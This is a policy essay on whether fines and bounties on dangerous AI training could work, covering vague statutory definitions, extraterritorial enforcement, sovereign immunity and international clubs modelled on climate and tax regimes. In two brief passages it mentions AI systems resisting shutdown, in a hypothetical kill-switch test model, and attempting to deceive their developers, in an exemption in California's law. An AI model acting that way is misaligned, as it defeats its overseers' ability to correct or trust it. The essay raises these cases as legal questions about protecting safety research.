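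Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil penalties than in criminal ones, but within limits. In 2012 the US Supreme Court set aside penalties against television broadcasters, including almost $1.24 million for a brief nude scene in *NYPD Blue*. The regulator had not given the stations fair notice that so short a scene would break its rules. Extinction Bounties proposes fines that could bankrupt people and raises the prospect of uninsured staff spending their lives in prison, so courts would probably demand a much clearer definition of the prohibited research.

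Bounty hunters would make a vague offence more dangerous. A public prosecutor can ignore a doubtful case, but a hunter may pursue it for the chance to earn a million dollars. Hunters might also threaten small laboratories that can't afford a trial, then settle for less than a lawyer would cost.

The definition of superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill has similar problems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. It is unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best experts, or how many tasks count as a broad range. If the standard is an average person doing office work, some models already on sale might qualify. The announcement from Sanders's office refers instead to systems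 that "surpass human intelligence", a higher standard. The bill should make clear which standard applies, so that a 20-year sentence doesn't depend on a judge's preference.

Broad definitions do less harm when no penalty depends on them. In the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes four sentences when someone asks for three. But officials use the term only to determine what to test for. The fine applies to developers who refuse the tests, and a developer can easily tell whether it has refused.

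A vague offence could also deter research that makes AI safer. Suppose a researcher trains a small model to resist being switched off, to test whether a new kill switch works. According to Sanders's office, the bill would ban systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", and the researcher has deliberately built a system with that ability. A court might decide that the ban didn't cover such a harmless model, but the researcher would have to risk prison to do the work.

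Fines would probably drive out careful researchers first. If an experiment carried a 5 per cent chance of a 1-million-dollar fine, the expected penalty would be 50,000 dollars. An academic with no profit to gain might well choose another subject, while a company that hoped to make billions from a more capable model would hardly notice that sum. Insurers could widen this gap, since a small safety group would struggle to pay a 50,000-dollar premium for every doubtful experiment.

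A vague limit has an advantage, because a company that doesn't know exactly where the limit is will stay further away from it. If the law forbids training with more than 10²⁶ operations, a company can stop just below that number. But a legislature can get the same safety margin from a clear rule by halving the limit, and safety researchers would then know which experiments they could do. The legislature would have to revise the limit, because limits based on computing go out of date.

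California's law includes some useful provisions. It counts the computing used for later training along with that used for the original run, so a developer can't stay under the limit by training a model in stages. Officials who review the definitions are asked to favour ones that people can apply before they start training and that outsiders can check. A model's attempt to deceive its developer doesn't count as a safety incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

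A similar exception to a fine on training would protect the kill-switch experiment, but companies would abuse it if they could qualify just by calling their work safety research. Requiring approval in advance would be safer. The researcher would describe the model, its size and the purpose of the experiment, and a regulator would have perhaps 30 days to answer. Approval would protect the researcher from a fine as long as the description was accurate. The regulator could publish its decisions without confidential details, so that later researchers wouldn't have to guess what qualifies.

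## Fining researchers in other countries

Congress could write a ban on training larger models so that it applied in Shenzhen as well as San Francisco. Such a law would be extraterritorial, meaning that it covers conduct outside the territory of the state that applies it. Extinction Bounties gives three American precedents for a superpower acting alone: the law against bribing foreign officials, sanctions that work through the dollar, and export controls.

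US penalties on foreign companies are the best evidence for Premise 5, that one state can impose the cost without international cooperation. Some have brought in billions of dollars. But the foreign companies that paid all had something to lose in the United States, and a laboratory abroad may have nothing to lose there.

### A valid fine that nobody collects

International lawyers distinguish a state's powers to make laws, to judge cases and to enforce the results. The power to make laws is the broadest, since a state may usually set rules for its own citizens abroad and for foreigners whose conduct affects people at home. Its courts need some connection with a defendant before they can judge a case, but they can rule against one who never turns up. Enforcement mostly stops at the border, because officials can't seize money or arrest people in another country without its consent.

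The American company Clearview AI built a facial-recognition database from billions of online photographs. European Union privacy law covers any company that handles data about people in the EU, wherever the company is. Regulators in several countries ruled that Clearview had broken this law and fined it about 100 million euros in total. By April 2025 Clearview had paid nothing, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The company has no known offices or assets in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. Greece tried to deliver notice of a 20-million-euro fine through its New York consulate, but nobody came to collect the document. Fortune (2024) reported that France fined the company a second time for not paying the first fine.

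The regulators can't rely on American courts to collect the fines. Courts often enforce foreign judgments that order one person to compensate another, but by long tradition they don't collect another country's fines. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825. A treaty can create an exception, but Solomon found none that covers these fines. For the same reason, a court in Beijing or Singapore could refuse to collect an American fine on research.

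### When a foreign company will pay

A state that can't collect abroad has to use what is already within its reach. The company may own assets there. It may also want to keep selling to the state's customers, using its banks or buying its products. Let A be the value of the assets the state can seize, and V the value to the company of continued access to the country. A company that refuses to pay loses both, so it will pay only if

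fine < A + V

Suppose A is 2 billion dollars and V is 6 billion. The company would pay a fine of 7 billion. If the fine were 12 billion, the company would do better to leave, and the state would collect only the 2 billion it can seize. The higher fine therefore cuts the state's income from 7 billion to 2 billion and raises the company's loss by only 1 billion.

This puts a second limit on Premise 6. Raising the fine for a domestic offender adds deterrence until it exceeds everything they own, but for an offender abroad the limit is their stake in the country imposing the fine, which may be much less.

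### Bribery cases

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids companies from bribing foreign officials to win business. It covers foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States. Since 1998 it has also covered other foreigners who do anything to further a bribe while in the country, even sending an email.

The German company Siemens paid 800 million dollars in 2008, more than 15 times the next largest settlement at the time. Airbus settled for 2.3 billion in 2020. Luskin and Vuona (2026) report in *Pattern or Paranoia* that nine of the ten largest settlements involved foreign companies. They also examined 82 cases resolved between April 2016 and January 2025, 40 of which involved foreign companies.

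One country can clearly make large foreign companies pay penalties for things they did mostly elsewhere. But these figures would not include a company with no American shareholders, customers or meetings, even if it paid many bribes.

Other governments also helped. Law professor Rachel Brewster counts eight of the ten largest cases as settlements shared with other countries (*Rachel Brewster on the Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, Corporate Crime Reporter). Brazil received 80 per cent of the penalties against the Brazilian company Odebrecht, and the United States and Switzerland received 10 per cent each. Brazil wanted to punish the bribery too. A government that is proud of its AI laboratories would be less willing to help punish them.

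A government can also become less willing to impose fines. In February 2025 President Trump paused new bribery cases, arguing that the law made American companies less competitive. Later that year, prosecutors reached two corporate settlements and indicted a third company, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which also enforces the law, announced no settlements under it in 2025 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). A president could make the same argument against fines on AI research, probably with more public support.

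### Payments in dollars

When two foreign banks pay each other in dollars, the money usually passes through a bank in New York, which brings the payment under American law. From 2004 to 2012 the French bank BNP Paribas moved more than 8.8 billion dollars through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions. It removed the clients' names from payment messages to avoid detection.

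In 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay 8.97 billion dollars, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. Only 140 million of this was formally a fine, and the rest was forfeiture. New York's financial regulator also suspended some of the bank's dollar business for a year. At the sentencing, the department called the penalty the largest ever in a criminal case. The bank could survive it, but losing all access to the dollar might have put the bank out of business.

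Few laboratories make international payments on that scale, but their banks do. The United States could put a laboratory on a sanctions list and threaten any bank that served it. The laboratory would then struggle to buy foreign equipment or pay foreign staff, which would raise the cost of its research even if it never paid a fine.

The United States treated the state-owned Turkish bank Halkbank much more leniently than BNP Paribas. American prosecutors charged Halkbank in 2019 with secretly moving $20 billion of restricted Iranian funds, which it denied. The courts let the prosecution proceed despite the bank's claims of immunity. In March 2026 the government agreed to drop the charges if Halkbank hired an outside monitor and stopped dealing with Iran. Halkbank paid nothing, although Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026) reports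 that Turkish officials had earlier proposed paying about $100 million.

Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the deal served American foreign policy, including efforts to free hostages and end the war in Gaza. Senator Schiff's office (2026) objected that the bank had not paid "a single dollar". A superpower that fines foreign laboratories will also want other things from their governments, and may drop the fines to get them.

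### Access to customers

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites with British users. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 18 million pounds or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (Ofcom, 2026) explains that Ofcom can ask a court to send bailiffs if the company has assets in Britain. If the company has none there, Ofcom has to look for people and property abroad, and some companies have arranged their affairs to make this difficult.

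A court can order internet providers to block a company's website if the company is still breaking the rules, but not just because it hasn't paid a fine. This would be a serious gap in a law on AI training, because a company may have finished training its model before it is fined. A better law would shut the company out of the market until it paid. The EU's fines on AI providers also depend on access to customers.

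Even a company with plenty of assets in the country that fines it may not pay for years. RTÉ (2026) found that companies had paid only about 20 million euros of the roughly 4 billion in fines that Ireland's data regulator had imposed. Most of the cases were under appeal.

A regulator can also threaten to fine a foreign company's local customers. The Dutch privacy authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview. The United States could fine American businesses that bought services based on a forbidden foreign model. It would be harder to stop businesses from using a model that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who its users are.

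### Chips and the tools to make them

American export rules cover American chips and many foreign products made with American technology. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-making tools, agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that reached the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. Both companies had large American operations, so collecting the money was easy.

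The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, is more informative about foreign offenders. In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The United States collected the money without seizing ZTE's factories, because ZTE needed American parts and expected to regain access to them if it paid.

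That threat is weaker against a Chinese AI developer today. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a developer there has less access left to lose. The United States could threaten to continue the restrictions if the developer trains a new model, but this would work only if the developer believed that complying would end them. Each cut-off also gives China another reason to build its own supply.

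The restrictions still make forbidden research more expensive for companies that never pay a fine. But they also raise the cost of harmless research, since the same chips can be used to train a larger chatbot or study proteins.

### Travel

People can also lose the freedom to travel. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). The managers might face jail, particularly if they visit Europe, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

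Losing the freedom to travel safely may deter an engineer whom no court could bankrupt. If the engineer would pay 50,000 dollars a year to travel safely, then losing that freedom for 20 years is as bad as the million-dollar fine that Extinction Bounties suggests. The threat would most deter scientists who have children at foreign universities or hope to work abroad, and would hardly deter those who already need official permission to leave their country.

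### Laws that forbid compliance

Governments sometimes forbid their companies to obey another country's law. Since 1996 an EU blocking law has prohibited European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, including those on Cuba and, since 2018, most of those on Iran. The law hasn't worked very well. The French oil company Total, which had far more to lose in the United States than in Iran, left a large Iranian gas project in 2018, after explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing.

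China went further in May 2026, when its commerce ministry issued its first blocking order, which forbade anyone in China to carry out American sanctions against five oil refineries. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the conflict this creates for banks and insurers that operate in both countries. American law requires them to freeze the refineries' money, which the Chinese order forbids.

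The Chinese energy company Haiyue is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about 40 million dollars because the banks froze or handed over a payment under American sanctions. If Haiyue wins, a bank that helps collect an American fine on AI research could lose the same amount in a Chinese court.

A regulation from April 2026 lets Chinese officials act against any foreign law that they think improperly reaches into China. Foreigners who help enforce such a law can be placed on a "Malicious Entity List". Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) lists the possible consequences, including frozen assets, entry bans and fines. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can also sue whoever helped enforce the law.

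These rules could do more damage to a bounty system than to an ordinary fine. In May 2026 the Chinese government banned anyone in China from helping an EU investigation into Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. A similar order would endanger an engineer at a Chinese laboratory who sent its computer logs to an American bounty hunter. The reward would have to be large enough to compensate the engineer for that danger or for having to live abroad.

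The United States also objects to foreign rules. Its Federal Trade Commission has warned American companies against obeying foreign censorship requirements, and mentioned Britain's Online Safety Act, according to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*. This would make it awkward for the United States to ask other countries to accept American fines.

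### Repayment and retaliation

A government that wants the research can repay the fine, either openly or by giving the company cheap electricity or a generous contract. If the fine is 7 billion dollars and the government thinks the model is worth 20 billion to the country, repaying it is a good bargain. The fine still makes the research more expensive for the country, but it now has to be large enough to deter the government, not just the company.

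Governments can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Within days China stopped the company's Chinese factories from exporting certain components, and European carmakers worried about shortages. The Dutch government backed down after about seven weeks. Its minister suspended the order in November, citing progress in talks with China.

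Allies also complain, usually in writing. A French parliamentarian's 2019 report called American law "a weapon of destruction" in an economic war against the rest of the world, including Europe. Luskin and Vuona found no sign that prosecutors in bribery cases treated foreign companies more harshly than similar American ones. Foreign companies tended to get worse terms because they were less willing to report themselves and cooperate. But enforcement can still look hostile, even if it is fair, when the largest penalties fall on foreigners.

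### State laboratories

A state laboratory has an extra defence, sovereign immunity, which protects foreign governments from most lawsuits and protects their property even when they lose.

In March 2025 a federal court ordered China and eight other Chinese defendants, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to pay Missouri more than $24 billion. None of them had defended the case. The judge found that they had hoarded protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, put Missouri's lost tax revenue at about $8 billion, and tripled that amount as antitrust law requires. Mississippi won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion that November.

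Neither state is likely to collect. The law professor William Dodge explains in Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) that a state can seize a foreign government's property only if the government used it for the commercial activity behind the claim. Missouri would need to find Chinese government property in the United States that China had used to hoard masks. Chinese-owned farmland and the Chinese government's American bonds don't qualify.

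A fine on research would be even harder to collect. The two states got past China's immunity from lawsuits by arguing that hoarding masks was a commercial activity. A government laboratory that sells nothing would have a good case that its research isn't commercial. American law also rules out punitive damages against a foreign state, though not against a separate state agency such as the Wuhan institute. Congress could change these rules, but other countries might then retaliate against American property. The law professor Chimène Keitner told the Salina Post (2025) that if Missouri violated China's immunity, China would have a good argument for doing the same to the United States.

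China has already responded with a lawsuit of its own. In November 2026, a court in Wuhan began hearing a defamation case against Missouri and several of its attorneys general, brought by the Wuhan city government, the virology institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The plaintiffs are reportedly seeking about $53 billion (*Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is slightly more than the two American judgments combined, and Missouri is about as unlikely to pay as China.

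### Three offenders

Suppose the United States imposes a fine of 12 billion dollars for each forbidden training run. As in the earlier example, the run would earn a company an extra 3 billion, and the chance of conviction is 30 per cent. The expected penalty is 3.6 billion, so the fine should deter anyone who would have to pay it in full. The table covers two US companies of different sizes, a Chinese company that sells abroad, and a state programme that sells nothing. As before, the Chinese company has 2 billion dollars of assets within reach and 6 billion of future business at stake.

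| Offender | Amount collected | Share of the fine | Offender's total loss | Average loss at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company worth 40 billion | 12 billion | 100% | 12 billion | 3.6 billion |
| US company worth 4 billion | 4 billion | 33% | 4 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chinese company that sells abroad | 2 billion | 17% | 8 billion | 2.4 billion |
| State programme that sells nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

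Only the large US company expects to lose more than the 3 billion it would gain.

A stop order or the threat of prison could still hold back the small US company. It might try to move abroad before it starts training, but it would need a licence to take advanced chips to some countries, and its American investors and customers would still be subject to US law.

No fine, however large, would deter the Chinese company in this example. It would pay a fine of 7 billion in full, but with a 30 per cent chance of conviction, its average loss would be only 2.1 billion. If the fine were above 8 billion, it would refuse to pay and lose 8 billion instead. To deter it, the United States would have to raise the chance of conviction above 38 per cent, but Chinese laws against helping foreign investigators make conviction less likely. At a 10 per cent chance, the average loss from refusing to pay would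 be 800 million.

Bank sanctions, supply cut-offs and travel bans could still add to the company's losses. If these cost it another 3 billion, its average loss at a 30 per cent chance would be 3.3 billion, and it would do better to obey. But if its government repaid even 2 billion of its losses, it would go ahead. A Chinese start-up with customers only in China has no foreign business to lose, so the fining state is in much the same position with it as with the state programme.

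A foreign government's research programme would not pay a fine of any size. Export controls could slow it down by making chips or laboratory equipment harder to get. Criminal charges might persuade some of its scientists to choose work that lets them travel, but are mostly symbolic against those who stay at home. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial. The programme will stop only if the government wants to stop it, because it fears an accident or because other countries offer it something in return.

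Fines could also push research into this last group. If an American fine made a project too expensive for a Chinese company, the Chinese government could take the project over, with the same staff and computers. The researchers could then escape the fine by changing employers, without leaving the country.

### Would insurers hold states to account?

Extinction Bounties argues that states running dangerous research programmes "cannot escape through bankruptcy or sovereign immunity", because insurers would guarantee payment of the fines.

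This assumes that the state buys the insurance. A rule that a foreign government must insure its laboratory is no easier to enforce than a fine on the laboratory. A government that rejects the fine has no reason to insure against it, and a fair premium for a 30 per cent chance of a 12-billion-dollar fine would be 3.6 billion dollars. An insurer that sold the policy would have to pay the claim and could recover nothing from the government, which would still be immune. Insurance can enforce a state's commitment only if the state has agreed to be bound by it, for example in a treaty.

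Insurers could have more influence over private companies abroad. A Chinese developer might need insurance to win foreign customers, and an international insurer with American assets might refuse to cover forbidden training. But the insurer might also have business in China, where refusing could break a blocking order. The developer could turn to a Chinese state insurer instead.

### Could fines lead to war?

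Extinction Bounties also argues that one country's fines would be "very unlikely" to lead to armed conflict, since they would affect only a few thousand leading AI researchers. This is probably right about the fines themselves. France has responded to foreign sanctions and investigations with a report, and China has responded with lawsuits, blocking orders and export bans.

The number of researchers is a poor reason for it, though, because governments may care a great deal about a few people. In December 2018 Canada arrested one Huawei executive, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians and held them for almost three years. China denied any connection but released them when Meng went home. Arresting a country's best AI scientists at foreign airports could cause a much worse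 quarrel, especially if its government thought its security depended on their work.

Economic pressure has preceded war before. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off most of its oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Japan needed the oil to continue its war in China, so the case is only remotely comparable to fining software engineers. It is closer to cutting off all chips to a government that believes it is in a race for military superiority.

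The risk of war therefore depends mainly on what the superpower does when the fines fail. It can accept an unpaid fine, as Missouri has. But if it believed the claim in Extinction Bounties that a single AI project could end humanity, it would find it hard to leave a foreign state programme alone just because it couldn't collect the money. It might consider sabotage or an attack on the data centre, and the other government would know that.

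## Getting other states to impose the same cost

China can fine a laboratory in Shenzhen more reliably than any other country can, but there is no world government to order it to do so. Every country would also rather benefit from the safety that other countries' penalties provide than impose its own. Economists have faced the same problem in climate change and company taxation, and their solutions could be adapted to dangerous research.

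### A club with tariffs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts with what a country does when nobody can compel it. If it counts only the damage that its own people suffer, it will charge polluters

national carbon price = country's share of the world economy × worldwide damage per tonne

If ten equal countries shared 25 dollars of damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, a country that counted only its own share would charge emitters 2.50 dollars a tonne. Real countries differ in size, and Nordhaus estimated that on average they would charge about 12 per cent of the price that reflects worldwide damage. A government that based its fine for dangerous research only on the harm to its own country would undercount the danger in the same way.

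A voluntary treaty hardly helps, because the agreed price rises as more countries join, and so does the amount each one could save by dropping out. In the simplest version of Nordhaus's model, only groups of two or three countries are stable.

Nordhaus proposed a club instead. Each member would charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows how this changes the decision for the United States if the price is 25 dollars a tonne and all other rich countries have joined. The figures are net benefits in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

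| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the gain in the second row comes from the 36.7 billion dollars that the United States would make from its own tariffs on countries that hadn't joined. That income would disappear once every country joined. Without it, joining would still be better than staying out, but by only 7.4 billion dollars.

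Nordhaus simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariffs on non-members, from zero to 10 per cent. No country joined when there was no tariff. At 25 dollars a tonne or less, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent brought in nearly every country. At 50 dollars, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible benefit. At 100 dollars, some countries stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because cutting emissions was very expensive while the tariff cost them no more than before.

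The last result matters most for a ruinous fine on research. Suppose frontier AI is worth 100 billion dollars a year to a country, and a club's tariff would cost it 30 billion a year. The country would join a club whose rules reduced the value of its AI industry by 20 billion, but not one that shut the industry down. The more the club demands, the higher the tariff must be, and a government that expects AI to decide the next war may refuse to join however high the tariff is.

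Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped that assumption and still found that a club could work. If the European Union and the United States founded it, every other country would accept a carbon price of up to 53 dollars, which would cut world emissions by 18.6 per cent. Adding China as a founder would raise the price to 89 dollars and the cut to 28 per cent, about two-thirds of what an ideal worldwide tax would achieve. Since every country would join, the members would never have to impose their tariffs.

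Extinction Bounties suggests that the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could lead a coalition that fines AI research. By analogy with the climate results, a coalition without China would have to settle for a weaker rule. It would also lack the country with the strongest rival laboratories.

Paying reluctant countries can also help. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* describes an arrangement that compensates countries that would otherwise lose too much by joining. This arrangement could support a carbon price of about $119 and halve emissions. A research club might similarly give members without frontier laboratories cheap access to existing models or vaccines developed elsewhere.

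Governments have not yet built a climate club that uses tariffs. The G7 countries launched a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it does not penalize non-members. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on most goods from non-members, and higher tariffs on carbon-intensive goods.

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It forbids members to trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member state has joined. But manufacturers soon found affordable substitutes, whereas a company that wants the world's most capable model has no alternative to training it.

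### Shutting out uncertified countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a club for AI. An international organisation would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips. The organisation would inspect national regulators, not companies, so developers wouldn't have to reveal their secrets to foreigners.

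A country could lose its own certificate if it failed to enforce these bans. Otherwise, each member would be tempted to keep trading with an outsider and leave the punishment to the others. A member that did this would risk losing access to the other members' markets, so members would have to conspire to avoid enforcing a ban.

The organisation could certify only countries that fine forbidden training at an agreed rate and actually collect the money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, citing research that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. It compares the import ban to the EU's AI Act, which bars AI systems that break its rules from the European market.

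Customs officers would struggle to apply the ban, though. They can test a chemical, but they can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a forbidden model to design a car's brakes. Members could demand paperwork for every product or ban whole categories of goods, and both would be expensive if the uncertified country were China.

The proposal also leaves out AI that a government builds for its military or intelligence services, so it doesn't cover the state programmes that fines can't reach.

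### Charging at the border

The European Union makes its own factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, and since January 2026 it has applied a matching charge to imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser. The importer can deduct any carbon price the manufacturer has already paid at home. If the European price is 80 euros a tonne and a foreign steelmaker has paid 30, the importer owes 50.

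The deduction gives the other government a reason to raise its own carbon price. If it raises the price to 80 euros, its steelmakers pay no more on what they sell to Europe, but the government collects the 50 euros that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, partly for this reason. The charge has little other track record yet, since under rules adopted in 2025 importers don't have to buy the first certificates until February 2027.

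Economic models suggest that such charges do little by themselves. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulation, border taxes cut world emissions by only 1.3 per cent, about 3.4 per cent of what full cooperation would have added. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give three reasons, and each has a counterpart in research:

- The taxes in the simulation depended on an industry's average emissions, so one factory gained nothing by becoming cleaner. The EU's charge avoids some of this by measuring individual factories where it can. A charge on all Chinese AI would likewise give a careful Chinese developer no reason to be careful.
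- Most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. A laboratory that sells nothing abroad would never pay a border charge either.
- When taxed countries use less fuel, it becomes cheaper for everyone else, who then burn more. If penalised developers bought fewer chips, their rivals could buy them for less.

A border charge on research might add 20 per cent to the price of a developer's services, unless its home country had already fined it for the forbidden training. This could influence a company that depends on foreign customers, but a profitable developer could pay the charge and continue the training.

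### Topping up another country's fine

The global minimum tax is a more aggressive version of the same idea. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay tax of at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country. If a subsidiary earns 100 million dollars in one country and pays only 5 million in tax, it owes another 10 million or so. The country where it earned the profit can collect this first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, any other participating country where the group does business can.

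A tax haven therefore can't attract these companies by charging them less, because other governments would collect the tax it gave up. Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when this threat led it to introduce one of 15 per cent for large multinationals, without any tariff or sanction.

It worked less well on the United States. Congress never adopted the rules, and in 2025 House Republicans proposed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. They dropped the proposal after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies, and the wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still owe the tax that a country charges on profits earned there, but if that tax falls short of the minimum, other countries can no longer collect the difference.

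A top-up fine could work much the same way. Suppose the members agree on a minimum fine of $12 billion for a forbidden training run, and the developer's own government fines it only $2 billion. Other members where the developer does business could collect the remaining $10 billion. A lenient fine at home would then save the developer nothing, and the home government would have a reason to impose the full fine and keep the money itself.

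This also avoids a legal problem, because each country would impose its own fine and wouldn't need a foreign court to collect it. But members still couldn't collect more than the developer's assets and future business in their countries were worth. And if the United States demanded the same exemption for its AI companies as for its taxpayers, most of the leading frontier developers would escape fines unless Congress imposed its own.

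### Paying a deposit first

In *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2009), the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed that countries put down money before they make a promise. The scheme has four steps:

1. Each country pays a deposit into a common fund.
2. If any country fails to pay, the fund returns all the money and the agreement lapses.
3. If everyone pays, each country decides whether to keep its promise.
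4. Countries that keep it get their deposits back, and those that break it lose them.

Like a fine, the deposit has to be larger if a country might cheat without being caught. If a country could gain 20 billion dollars by secretly letting its laboratories continue the research, and the others had a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the deposit would have to exceed 40 billion dollars.

The second step prevents free riding. A country can't stay out and benefit from everyone else's restraint, because the others won't restrain themselves unless it joins. But this also lets one hostile or reckless government block the whole agreement. The rules could let the agreement take effect with, say, 20 countries, but any others could then benefit without joining.

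A deposit also solves the problem of collecting from a sovereign state, since the fund already has the money. But governments may not trust the fund. In 2022 Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine, and China would surely remember that if asked to put billions in a foreign account. No major climate treaty relies on such deposits.

The table compares what each device does to a country that stays out, and what the members would have to check.

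| Device | Cost of staying out | What members must check |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff club | Tariffs on the country's exports | Whether each member really fines the research |
| Import ban | Lost customers, and perhaps lost chips | Whether regulators do their job, and which goods used forbidden AI |
| Border charge | A charge on AI services it sells to members | What its developers trained and what they paid at home |
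| Top-up fine | Other countries collect the money | The same |
| Deposit | The agreement fails for everyone | Whether each country kept its promise |

Every way of getting other states to impose the same penalties needs verification, which is harder for research than for trade or tax. Officials can weigh steel at the port and read a company's accounts, but a government that wants its laboratories to win has a strong reason to hide an AI training run.

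Arms control gives some reason to think that rival states can verify each other's compliance. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as missile bases, though inspectors would also have to find out what the computers were doing. Virology laboratories are harder to monitor because they are small and the same equipment can be used for forbidden or ordinary experiments.

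### The shipping levy

A charge on ships' emissions should be one of the easier global charges to enforce. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, already sets pollution rules for shipping. Inspectors can check foreign ships in port, so ships from a country that rejected the rules would still be subject to them when docking elsewhere.

In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, whose two main parts are a worldwide fuel standard and a price on greenhouse gas emissions (IMO, 2025). Ships that missed their targets would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their fleets.

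The members still had to adopt the draft formally. On 10 October 2025, the United States threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for it, according to the Sabin Center's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) lists sanctions and visa restrictions among the threats. A week later, Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas.

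In effect, the United States had used threats to make joining expensive, the reverse of Nordhaus's climate club, which makes it expensive to stay out.

The United States then tried to end the framework altogether. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* quotes a draft State Department cable that proposed to "end consideration" of it. In September, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework had come through another round of talks largely intact. Most of the countries that spoke at a working group in late November still backed its design, but the group couldn't agree on a text, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

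The main talks ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, feared that forcing a decision would make later work harder, including work on the rules for verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Members will negotiate a new text in April 2027. The first ships would have to comply in 2030, two years later than originally planned. The United States opposes any compulsory levy and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as a cleaner fuel (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

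The new outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that a shipping company that missed its target could invest in projects to reduce emissions instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on them. If a fine on AI research had a similar option, a developer that trained a forbidden model could invest the money in a start-up that sells safety software and make a profit.

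Most IMO members, including the EU, China and Brazil, supported the original framework, but it failed to pass because two large oil producers and their allies objected. It failed even though ships are much easier to inspect than secret laboratories. The United States has an even larger stake in frontier AI than in marine fuel, so a worldwide fine on AI research probably can't begin without American support.

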